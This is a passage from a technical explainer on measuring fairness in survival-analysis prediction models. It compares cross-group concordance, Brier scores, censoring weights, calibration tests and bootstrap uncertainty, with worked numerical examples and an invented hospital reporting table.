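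Wang and colleagues conclude that the new metrics reveal disparities that within-group scores miss. But the two metrics give conflicting results about which groups are worse off. Hispanic and Asian patients have the highest gCI values in the table and the lowest gAUC values, while patients with public insurance have the lowest gCI and the highest gAUC. The paper doesn't explain these reversals, but they may have arisen because the groups were followed for different lengths of time. The gCI can use a pair only if the second person was still under observation when the first had the event, and its formula doesn't weight pairs to correct for censoring. The gAUC doesn't have that restriction, so the two metrics may cover quite different cross-group pairs.

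The gCI also combines the two directions that xCI separates. It counts each pair once, so in the example with six people each group has 12 pairs. The model ranks 6 of them correctly, which gives both groups a gCI of 0.5. With only two groups, the cross-group pairs are the same for both, so any difference between the two gCIs comes from the number of within-group pairs and the share of them that the model ranks correctly.

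### When a correct model has unequal scores

A large difference between two xCIs can come from a model that is exactly right. *Towards Fair Predictions* includes a simulation in which members of one group live 2.2 times as long as otherwise similar members of the other. Survival also depends on one measured feature and on chance, which matter equally. From these settings we can calculate the xCIs for three models that differ only in how much longer they assume the first group lives:

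| Assumed ratio of survival times | Member of shorter-lived group dies first | Member of longer-lived group dies first | All cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (correct) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 (no difference) | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

All three models rank 75% of the pairs within each group correctly. The correct model has a cross-group difference of 0.54, more than twice the largest one in the stroke study. When a member of the longer-lived group dies first, often no model could have predicted it from the features. A developer could make the two xCIs equal by understating the difference between the groups, but the model would then misorder more cross-group pairs.

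The stroke results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the true risks differ. *Towards Fair Predictions* adds that the harm depends on the decision. For example, a higher risk score may bring a patient earlier treatment or keep a defendant in jail.

#### Event rates and the Brier score

Differences in event rates affect the Brier score too. If everyone in group 1 has a 90% chance of surviving the year and everyone in group 2 has a 50% chance, predicting these probabilities gives expected scores of 0.09 and 0.25. Group 2 has the worse score only because its outcomes are less certain.

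| Predictions for groups 1 and 2 | Brier score, group 1 | Brier score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last model has equal scores for the two groups, but its predictions for group 1 are wrong by 40 percentage points. The model in the second row is wrong by 20 points for group 1 and exactly right for group 2, yet group 1 has the better score.

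This is a problem for any method that selects models by how equal their Brier scores are. Do and colleagues chose the settings for their FAST method this way, but their 5% limit on lost accuracy would have ruled out an error as large as the one in the last row. In *understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, THIS Institute, a healthcare research centre in Cambridge, makes the broader criticism that existing fairness methods often only lower performance for the advantaged group. It recommends reporting how much each group would benefit from using the model.

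Scaling each group's score against the Kaplan–Meier forecast for that group removes much of the effect of event rates. The correct model in the table then scores 0 in both groups, because no forecast could improve on the group average. The last model scores −1.78 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. But scaled scores still depend on how much risk varies within each group.

#### The spread of risk and the C-index

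The C-index also depends on how much risk varies within a group. Suppose half the members of group 1 have four times the hazard of the other half, while in group 2 the ratio is 1.5. A correct Cox model gives everyone in the same half of a group the same score.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different halves, ranked correctly | 80% | 60% |
| Pairs from the same half, tied | 50% | 50% |
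| C-index | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Each kind of pair makes up half of the total, and a tie counts as half a point. The model already uses all the available information about both groups, so further training could not raise the score for group 2.

The PREVENT equations' higher C-index for women might have a similar explanation. Women's risks may vary more than men's, so the higher score doesn't show that the equations suit women better.

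#### Comparing like with like

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. The best possible model gives each person the true probability of the event for someone with the same features. Even this model can perform better in some groups than in others in every case they studied, whether the groups differ in their features, in how often the event happens, or in how the features relate to the event. More data can't fix this, even if the data represent every group properly.

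They suggest supplementing ordinary group scores with a comparison that adjusts for a known difference between the groups. For example, suppose that in both groups, patients with low-grade tumours have a 90% chance of survival and those with high-grade tumours have a 50% chance. In group 1, 80% of patients have low-grade tumours, and in group 2, 20% do. A model that predicts these chances correctly has a Brier score of 0.122 in group 1 and 0.218 in group 2. If we weight the whole population so that 20% have low-grade tumours, its score is also 0.218, so tumour grade accounts for the entire difference. If group 2 had scored 0.238 instead, tumour grade would leave a difference of 0.020 unexplained.

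Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census survey data, divided by race and ethnicity. The recorded features accounted for a good part of the differences between groups in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not in predicting whether someone had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

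A bad model can pass the adjusted comparison. Suppose a model wrongly predicts 70% survival for every patient with a high-grade tumour. Its Brier score rises to 0.130 in group 1 and 0.250 in group 2, but the score in the weighted population is also 0.250, so the adjusted comparison shows no difference. Yet the share of patients who get a wrong prediction is four times as large in group 2 as in group 1.

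The best possible model also depends on which data people chose to collect. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists noisier measurements, biased records of outcomes and selective data collection as reasons why a model may perform worse for one group. If a hospital measures blood pressure less carefully in one group, even the best model will rank that group less accurately. That difference in scores comes from the measurements rather than the model, and the hospital could improve them.

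### When one group is followed for less time

Differences in censoring can create a gap between group scores or hide one. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and nobody has died by year 3. All of group 1 are still under observation then, but half of group 2 have left at random. The model's true Brier scores are 0.10 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
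| True Brier score | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Weights from one censoring curve for everyone | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Weights from a separate curve for each group | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.150 |

As in the earlier example with tumour grades, a single censoring curve counts group 1 as 133 people and group 2 as 67. The overall score is then better than the true one, and the two group scores are equal even though the true score for group 2 is twice as high. Separate curves, which give a weight of 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, produce the true scores.

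The same remedy works for xCI. *Towards Fair Predictions* weights a pair whose first event comes at time t by 1/(Gₐ(t) · G_b(t)), where Gₐ and G_b are the two groups' censoring curves. With the figures above, the weight would be 1 for a pair from group 1, 2 for a mixed pair, and 4 for a pair from group 2. The proof that this works assumes that, within each group, leaving the study is unrelated to both the event time and the risk score.

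Weights can't replace observations that nobody made. The model in the earlier example, which ranked 80% of early pairs and 60% of late pairs correctly, had a C-index of 0.70 with full follow-up and 0.80 when the study stopped after a year. If one group has full follow-up and another has only a year, this model will seem to work better for the group with the shorter follow-up. A fair comparison has to use the same cut-off time for both groups, even though this means ignoring the later years of the group with longer follow-up.

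### Which scores detect planted bias?

In 2022 Sonabend and colleagues tested whether the difference between two groups' scores grows as the data for one group get worse. They randomly split each of 29 published survival data sets into two halves and treated one half as the disadvantaged group. They then either scrambled the features of some members of that group, so that those features were unrelated to event time, or deleted some members. Scrambling imitates poor measurement, and deletion imitates a failure to recruit people from the group.

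They increased the share of affected people from 0% to 90%, trained a random survival forest on each half, and repeated every split ten times. They counted a score as detecting the bias if its difference between the halves rose consistently with the amount of damage and the slope in a regression was also significant.

The table gives the average difference between the halves for all eight scores. The first four rows show scores scaled against the Kaplan–Meier forecast.

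| Score | Features scrambled, 0% → 90% | People deleted, 0% → 50% → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score | 0.054 → 0.113 | 0.047 → 0.052 → 0.117 |
| Integrated log score | 0.049 → 0.096 | 0.042 → 0.048 → 0.104 |
| Weighted log-likelihood | 0.017 → 0.019 | 0.017 → 0.055 → 0.086 |
| Log-likelihood for censored data | 0.019 → 0.027 | 0.026 → 0.063 → 0.101 |
| Harrell's C-index | 0.034 → 0.138 | 0.032 → 0.040 → 0.116 |
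| Uno's C-index | 0.038 → 0.141 | 0.040 → 0.044 → 0.116 |
| Actual deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.028 → 0.036 | 0.028 → 0.043 → 0.270 |
| D-calibration | 2.68 → 3.01 | 2.85 → 2.93 → 3.81 |

Both concordance indices, both integrated scores and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths detected both kinds of damage. The two log-likelihoods detected only the deletions, and D-calibration detected neither. This experiment used a variant of the Brier score that counts only people whose event was observed, so the result may not apply exactly to Graf's version.

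The ratio of deaths passed the test, but it hardly changed when the features were scrambled. This makes sense because a forest that learns nothing from the features can still predict the group's average survival, and so get the total number of deaths about right. A group could therefore have good calibration and a C-index near 0.5. Sonabend and colleagues consider concordance best at capturing bias but warn that it ignores calibration. They see promise in the two integrated scores because these reflect both concordance and calibration.

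The experiment shows that the scores respond to a gap in data quality that the researchers created, but not how to interpret a gap in real data. The two halves were random samples from the same population, so they lacked the systematic differences in event rates, spread of risk and follow-up that make real group scores hard to compare. Each half also had its own forest, so the experiment couldn't reveal a model that ranks one whole group above the other, as in the example with six people.

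Some of the differences were also due to chance. With no planted bias, Harrell's C-index still differed by 0.03 on average between the halves. Some data sets had fewer than 200 people, which left fewer than 100 in each half. The Brier score is just as unstable in small groups. If every member of a group has a 90% chance of survival and the model predicts exactly that, the expected score is 0.09, but in a sample of 100 people the score will typically fall between about 0.04 and 0.14.

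Chance can also hide a real problem. Deleting half of the disadvantaged group raised the average difference in Harrell's C-index only from 0.032 to 0.040. *KAISEN* points out that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in each case, so a report of equal scores needs to include the number of people and events in each group and a confidence interval for the difference.

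## How should a fair and an ordinary model be compared?

A test set is a sample, so every score would differ slightly if other people were in it. The reported differences between fair and ordinary models are often smaller than this sampling error. A comparison therefore has to start by estimating how uncertain the scores are.

### The standard error of a C-index

The standard error of a score measures how much it typically varies from one test set to another. It is hard to calculate for the C-index because each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, describe a method called the infinitesimal jackknife, which calculates how the index would change if one person counted slightly more:

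influence = (person's correct pairs − C × person's comparable pairs) / all comparable pairs

The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared influences. For the five invented patients, whose C-index is 0.857, the influences are:

| Patient | Comparable pairs | Ranked correctly | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.082 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.020 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −0.082 |
| D | 3 | 2 | −0.082 |
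| E | 3 | 3 | 0.061 |

This gives a standard error of 0.155. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 0.55 to 1.16, but a C-index can't exceed 1. Therneau and Atkinson avoid this problem by calculating the interval for log(C/(1 − C)) and converting it back. Their method gives 0.33 to 0.99, which is so wide that we learn almost nothing about the model from five patients.

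In a colon cancer trial of 929 patients, about half of whom died, the C-index was 0.656 with a 95% interval of 0.630 to 0.681, which implies a standard error of about 0.013. Hu and Chen's test set, a fifth of the FLC data, has about 1,575 people and 430 deaths. The number of deaths is close to that in the colon trial, but models score about 0.80 on FLC, and the index varies less when it is closer to 1, so a reasonable estimate of the standard error is 0.011.

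The *bootstrap* is a slower method that works for any score. We draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and calculate the score again. After 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give an interval. We recalculate any censoring weights each time but don't refit the model.

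### Two models, the same people

Two models tested on the same people share much of their sampling error, because a patient who dies unexpectedly early makes both scores worse. The difference between the scores is therefore often more certain than either score. In data on 137 lung cancer patients, Therneau and Atkinson compared Cox models with C-indices of 0.712 and 0.738, each with a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.026 would have a standard error of 0.031. Its actual standard error was 0.017, which was still too large to show that the second model was better.

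Therneau and Watson (2017), in *The concordance statistic and the Cox model*, give an example where the data were barely enough to distinguish two models. Adding patients' ratings of their own health raised the C-index from 0.60 to 0.64 among 228 patients, and the difference had a standard error of 0.02.

A *paired bootstrap* does the same for other scores. It calculates both models' scores on each resampled test set and records the difference. Both models must be scored on the same people, so if missing data prevents one model from scoring someone, that person has to be left out for both.

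### Differences between groups

Scores for single groups are less certain because each group has fewer events. *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* lists 4,347 women and 3,524 men in the FLC data, of whom about 27% died. A fifth of these people would include about 230 women and 195 men who died. The standard errors of the two within-group C-indices would be about 0.015 and 0.016. The groups do not overlap, so the standard error of the difference between the C-indices would be √(0.015² + 0.016²), or about 0.022.

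Concordance imparity varies less because both groups' concordance fractions include the same mixed pairs, which largely cancel out in the difference between them. With two groups of similar size, this difference is about half the difference between the within-group indices, so its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

On FLC, Hu and Chen's linear Cox models had imparities between age groups of 0.54% without DRO and 0.05% with it. The standard error for the age groups is probably similar to the one for men and women. If so, a model that ranked both groups equally well in the whole population would still have an average imparity of about 0.9% in test sets of this size. So neither imparity is evidence of a real gap, and the 0.05% doesn't show that the true gap is below 1%.

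The fall from 0.54% to 0.05% could still reflect a real change, since both models were tested on the same people. But imparity ignores which group has the higher score. If DRO shifts the difference by 0.5 percentage points in favour of women, the gap closes if men were ahead by 0.5 points in the population, but grows to 0.8 if women were already ahead by 0.3. A paired bootstrap should therefore use the signed difference between the groups.

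In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, for testing a model on new people. Comparing groups requires roughly that many events in each group. Do and colleagues compare four racial groups in the SUPPORT data, including 290 Hispanic patients and 191 in a group called "other". A test set with a fifth of the data would contain only about 35 deaths among the Hispanic patients and 28 in the "other" group.

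No simple formula gives the sample size a survival model needs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends simulating test sets with plausible event times, censoring and prediction errors, to see how precise the scores would be. Researchers can also do this for an existing data set before deciding which groups to compare.

### Ten refits on one test set

Many papers report a standard deviation beside each score, but it often doesn't measure sampling error. Hu and Chen trained each model ten times and scored every version on the same test set. Their ordinary Cox model on FLC had an average C-td of 0.8032 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, so retraining hardly changed the score. The error from using one particular test set is about 50 times as large, but the standard deviation doesn't include it because the test set never changed.

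Choosing a new random test set for each repetition captures both sources of variation, but the repetitions are not independent. If each test set contains a fifth of the data, any two share about a fifth of their members, and the training sets overlap even more. Dividing the standard deviation by √10, as if there were ten separate studies, would make the average look more certain than it is.

*Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) uses nested cross-validation to estimate this uncertainty better. This method repeats the splitting within each training set. It also requires the variance of the C-index in each held-out part, which the paper estimates with the infinitesimal jackknife.

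The right method depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between two finished models can use a paired bootstrap. A researcher who claims that a training method produces fairer models also has to show that the result holds when the training data change.

### Choosing the settings and the results

Researchers usually train a fair model with many settings and keep the one with the best fairness score on validation data. That score is partly luck. Suppose ten settings all rank two groups equally well in the population, but sampling error gives each an average imparity of 1% on the validation data. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the ten would typically be about 0.14%. On a new test set, the chosen model's imparity would average about 1% again. The effect is smaller in practice because similar models make similar errors, but it is still a reason to report only test results and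 to choose the settings before looking at them.

A model tuned for a low F_CG will probably do well on F_CG, so its other scores are a better test of whether it is fairer more broadly. On FLC, for example, Hu and Chen's deep DRO-Cox had a low imparity only when it was tuned using imparity.

An ordinary model should also be tuned over the same number of settings as the fair model. If the fair model is selected from 20 settings and the ordinary one has a single setting, part of the fair model's advantage may come from the extra choice. A useful control is an ordinary model with a standard penalty on large parameters, tuned by the same fairness rule. Comparing the fair model with this control would show whether the fairness penalty does more than shrink the predictions.

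Tuning can also bring sensitive attributes back into a method that was meant to avoid them. DRO doesn't use groups in its loss, but Hu and Chen chose its minimum subpopulation size using metrics that depend on groups. They leave open how to choose it without such metrics.

With several data sets, attributes and metrics, a fair model will probably beat the ordinary one somewhere by chance. Da Silva and Alvares limited this problem by applying Holm's correction to their five hypotheses. The smallest of the five p-values has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one misses its threshold. They also labelled the analyses they added later, including their comparison of predicted and actual hard-drive failures.

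### Plotting the whole trade-off

Testing each method at a single setting shows one compromise between accuracy and fairness, and someone willing to give up more or less accuracy might prefer another method. Hu and Chen instead plot C-td against F_CI and F_CG as a curve for each method, with one point for each minimum subpopulation size. The best curve is closest to the corner with high accuracy and low unfairness.

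C-td alone is a poor choice for the accuracy axis, because shrinking all of a Cox model's risk scores lowers F_CG without changing C-td. A model shrunk this way would look better on the plot than almost any real method. With the IBS instead, the loss of useful information would be visible, because shrinking would move the model's score towards that of the Kaplan–Meier forecast.

The second axis can also change the result for real methods. When F_CG guided the tuning on SEER, DRO-DeepHit and a version of DeepHit with Rahman and Purushotham's group penalty had similar C-td values (0.695 and 0.699). DRO-DeepHit had a much lower F_CG (0.0002 against 0.0034), but a higher IBS (0.412 against 0.181) and a higher imparity between racial groups (3.3% against 1.7%).

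A fuller comparison would plot C-td and the scaled IBS separately and include both a fairness metric that uses outcomes and one that compares only predictions. Researchers can use validation data to choose a point on each curve, then report that point's test results with intervals.

### Calibration at a chosen date

The simplest check for a group is to compare its average predicted survival with its Kaplan–Meier estimate. Do and colleagues ran this check on FLC with an ordinary neural Cox model that didn't use sex as a feature. The predicted curve for men was close to the observed one, but the curve for women was too low, so the model overestimated their risk.

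Errors can cancel out within a group, so a second check divides its members into bins by predicted risk, as fair calibration does. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is then

ECE = Σ (share of people in the bin) × |observed risk − average predicted risk|

Comparing calibration can reveal problems that other scores miss. On the FLC dataset, Keya's penalties and DRO lowered the C-index of Do and colleagues' neural Cox model by only about 3%, but raised its calibration error from 2.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The difference in calibration error between men and women doubled, even though the difference between their Brier scores fell by 15%.

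The ECE doesn't show the direction of a group's error. It is the same for a group whose predicted risk is 5 points too high as for one whose predicted risk is 5 points too low. It is also inflated in small groups. If everyone's true risk is 50% and a model predicts exactly that, ten bins of 20 people will give an ECE of about 9 points by chance, and ten bins of 200 will give about 3. A plot of predicted and observed risk for each group, with intervals, shows the direction of any error and whether it could be due to chance.

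### D-calibration

D-calibration, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the test that the hard-drive model failed. It groups people into ten equal intervals by their predicted survival probability at the time of their event, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether each interval contains about a tenth of them. Each censored person's count is split among the intervals that their event could still fall in.

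Suppose a patient leaves the study when their predicted survival probability is 0.45. If the curve is right, their predicted survival probability at the time of the event is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.45. The patient therefore counts as 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, of a patient in the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, and as 0.1/0.45, or 0.22, in each of the four intervals below it.

This treatment weakens the test when many people are censored early. Someone censored when their predicted survival is 0.98 adds about a tenth to every interval, so if most people in a group are censored like this, the counts will look even almost regardless of whether the model is right. The method also assumes that censored people later have events as the model predicts, which would be untrue if censoring were dependent.

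A model passes the D-calibration test more easily in a small group, as with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in fair calibration. Lillelund and colleagues point out that D-calibration gives a p-value and not a loss to minimise. The share of people in each interval is more useful than the p-value for comparing groups.

A model can also pass a test overall and fail it in every group, which only testing each group separately would show. The Kaplan–Meier forecast passes overall because it gives everyone the population's survival curve. But if one group lives longer than the other, the forecast is too pessimistic for the longer-lived group and too optimistic for the other.

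### What will people use the model for?

For a new general-purpose method, Lillelund and colleagues advise reporting at least one measure each of ranking, prediction error and calibration. For a model with a known use, their advice to match the main score to the purpose applies to each group:

| Use | What has to be right | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | the order of patients within and between groups | within-group C-index and xCI in both directions |
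| Treatment above a risk threshold | risk at one date, especially near the threshold | calibration and Brier score at that date in each group |
| Advice about prognosis | the whole survival curve | IBS, D-calibration and calibration at several dates in each group |

When a model is used to order a waiting list, a constant error in everyone's hazard does no harm, but ranking one group too low is harmful even if the model ranks the people within each group perfectly.

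A constant error can do harm when treatment depends on a risk threshold. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and a model predicts 8% for patients whose true risk is 12%. None of these patients gets treatment, however well the model ranks them.

The dates should also fit the use. Therneau and Atkinson give the example of patients who return every four years. Doctors will update the predictions at each visit, so accuracy at ten years matters little for their care. Therneau and Atkinson therefore reject the idea that a C-index should estimate its value under unlimited follow-up, which they see as Uno's unstated assumption. They looked among eight data sets for the one where Uno's weights were most likely to matter, and there the weights changed the index only from 0.823 to 0.805. They say the choice of time range often matters more.

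### A reporting table

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital plans to offer preventive treatment to everyone with a predicted five-year risk above 20%. It tests an ordinary Cox model and a fair version on 3,000 people in group 1 and 1,000 in group 2. During ten years of follow-up, 900 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2 have the event. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap.

| Invented results | Ordinary model | Fair model | Difference (95% interval) |
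|---|---|---|---|
| C-td, everyone | 0.742 | 0.731 | −0.011 (−0.018 to −0.004) |
| C-td within group 1 | 0.745 | 0.733 | −0.012 (−0.020 to −0.004) |
| C-td within group 2 | 0.729 | 0.724 | −0.005 (−0.018 to 0.008) |
| IBS, years 0 to 10 | 0.158 | 0.151 | −0.007 (−0.011 to −0.003) |
| Brier score at five years | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| Average predicted five-year risk, group 1 (observed: 20%) | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
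| Average predicted five-year risk, group 2 (observed: 28%) | 27% | 21% | −6 points |
| Offered treatment, among group 1 members with an event within five years | 64% | 68% | 4 points (2 to 6) |
| Offered treatment, among group 2 members with an event within five years | 74% | 61% | −13 points (−18 to −8) |

The ordinary model has the better C-td and the fair model has the better IBS, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The group results show that the ordinary model is better for the hospital's treatment decision. The fair model gives the two groups similar average risks, but the true risks differ, so using it would deny treatment to more of the people in group 2 who need it. Its better IBS comes from its predictions for later years, which the hospital doesn't use in its decision.

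Neither model is good enough yet for advice about ten-year prognosis. If the ordinary model underestimates every patient's chance of survival in later years, the hospital could re-estimate the model's baseline hazard. This would improve the later predictions without changing C-td, and the hospital could then test the model again on new patients.

The report should also state how the researchers chose the settings, what they assumed about censoring, and which software they used. Sierra and colleagues found that most packages give half a point to a pair with tied predictions, but that SurvivalEVAL leaves such pairs out under two of its four options. This difference matters more for fair models if they give many people the same prediction. A model that predicts the same curve for everyone scores 0.5 if tied pairs get half a point, and has no score if they are left out.
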